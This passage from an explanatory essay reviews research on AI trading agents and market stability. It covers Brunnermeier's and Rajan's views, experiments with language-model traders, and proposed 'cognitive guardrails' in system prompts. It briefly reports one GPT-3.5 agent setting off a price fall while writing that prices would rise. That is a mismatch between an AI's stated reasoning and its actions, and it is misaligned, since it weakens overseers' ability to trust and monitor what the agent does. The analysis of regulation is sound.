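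- less transparency, since a predictable bank is easier to exploit, and no deliberate vagueness either, because AI would see through anything short of real randomness
- direct intervention in credit markets, with less reliance on traders to transmit policy
- influence over how developers train the underlying models

He favours keeping some segments of financial markets separate, so that people can still trade if AI-driven markets fail. He also considers trading halts partly an illusion, whereas Anand and colleagues regard them as essential.

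Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and deliberately chose an extreme scenario. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. Experiments on language models give his scenario limited support so far. Among trend followers in the pension-fund market, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini earned well below the maximum, so neither came close to predicting the others perfectly. Stronger models have since replaced both, and a central bank planning years ahead has reason to consider what the newer ones could do. Anand and colleagues also traced most of DeepSeek-R1's decisions to beliefs it wrote down, which is some evidence against the idea that nobody can interpret such agents. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to an agent's behavior, since one GPT-3.5 agent set off a fall in prices while writing that they would rise.

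Raghuram Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, doubted that AI would make markets qualitatively different. He argued that human traders' behaviour is also hard to explain, and that regulators already deal with this by requiring collateral, limiting borrowing and making traders share in losses. He thought the greatest danger might be many AI systems acting alike, as the computerised selling strategies of 1987 did. To see how likely that was, he asked three chatbots to rewrite a nursery rhyme more elegantly and got three different poems. He also cited Anand and colleagues' finding that differences between AI systems make them harder to coordinate and predict.

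The poems are weak evidence about trading, because a nursery rhyme has many good rewrites while a mispriced share calls for one response. The evidence from trading scenarios is less reassuring, since Ross and colleagues found that different models' judgements overlap considerably. Differences between models make it less likely that agents will all exit at once, but in the fund experiment disagreement among agents made the number of redemptions unpredictable.

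Rajan concluded that changes in policy need more experience and debate. Central bankers seemed to agree. Saphir, who covered the symposium for Reuters, reported that attendees were more concerned with more immediate questions, such as AI's effect on productivity and jobs. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, told her that papers that "help frame stark alternatives" could lead to a robust conversation.

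### Safeguards written into prompts

Ouyang and Sui more specifically propose that regulators could require developers to put "cognitive guardrails", instructions that steer agents towards fundamental value, into the system prompts of commercial trading agents. In their call market, a prompt that discouraged extrapolation removed most of the overpricing. They argue that an AI trader's habits can be programmed, whereas human biases are notoriously hard to remove. The instructions would act before a bubble forms, unlike trading halts, which take effect after a price has moved.

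The proposal is cheap and easy to test. Its largest weakness is that every agent in the experiment knew the share was worth 14 and could be prompted to trust that number. No regulator knows what a real share is worth, and agents told to rely on fundamentals would each have to estimate them, perhaps with the same errors as every other agent on the same model.

Traders would also have a reason to remove the instructions. Like an agent that sticks to the true value in the pension-fund market, a firm whose agents obeyed the guardrails during a bubble could fall behind competitors whose agents did not, and the bubble would continue anyway. Ouyang and Sui gave every agent in the market the same prompt, so their experiment cannot show how many would have to comply. They also do not explain how a regulator would check the prompts of private firms, which can change them in seconds. Some of the prompts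 they tested made bubbles larger.

They acknowledge other limits. Their markets had no human traders, and real assets have values that change over time. Many commercial trading systems use reinforcement learning or specially trained models, which may have no prompt to regulate. New models may respond differently to the same prompt. Retraining reduced Qwen3-32B's overreaction far more than a warning in its prompt did. This supports Brunnermeier's idea of influencing how developers train the models, but regulators would have to decide which forecasts are correct before anyone knows the outcome.
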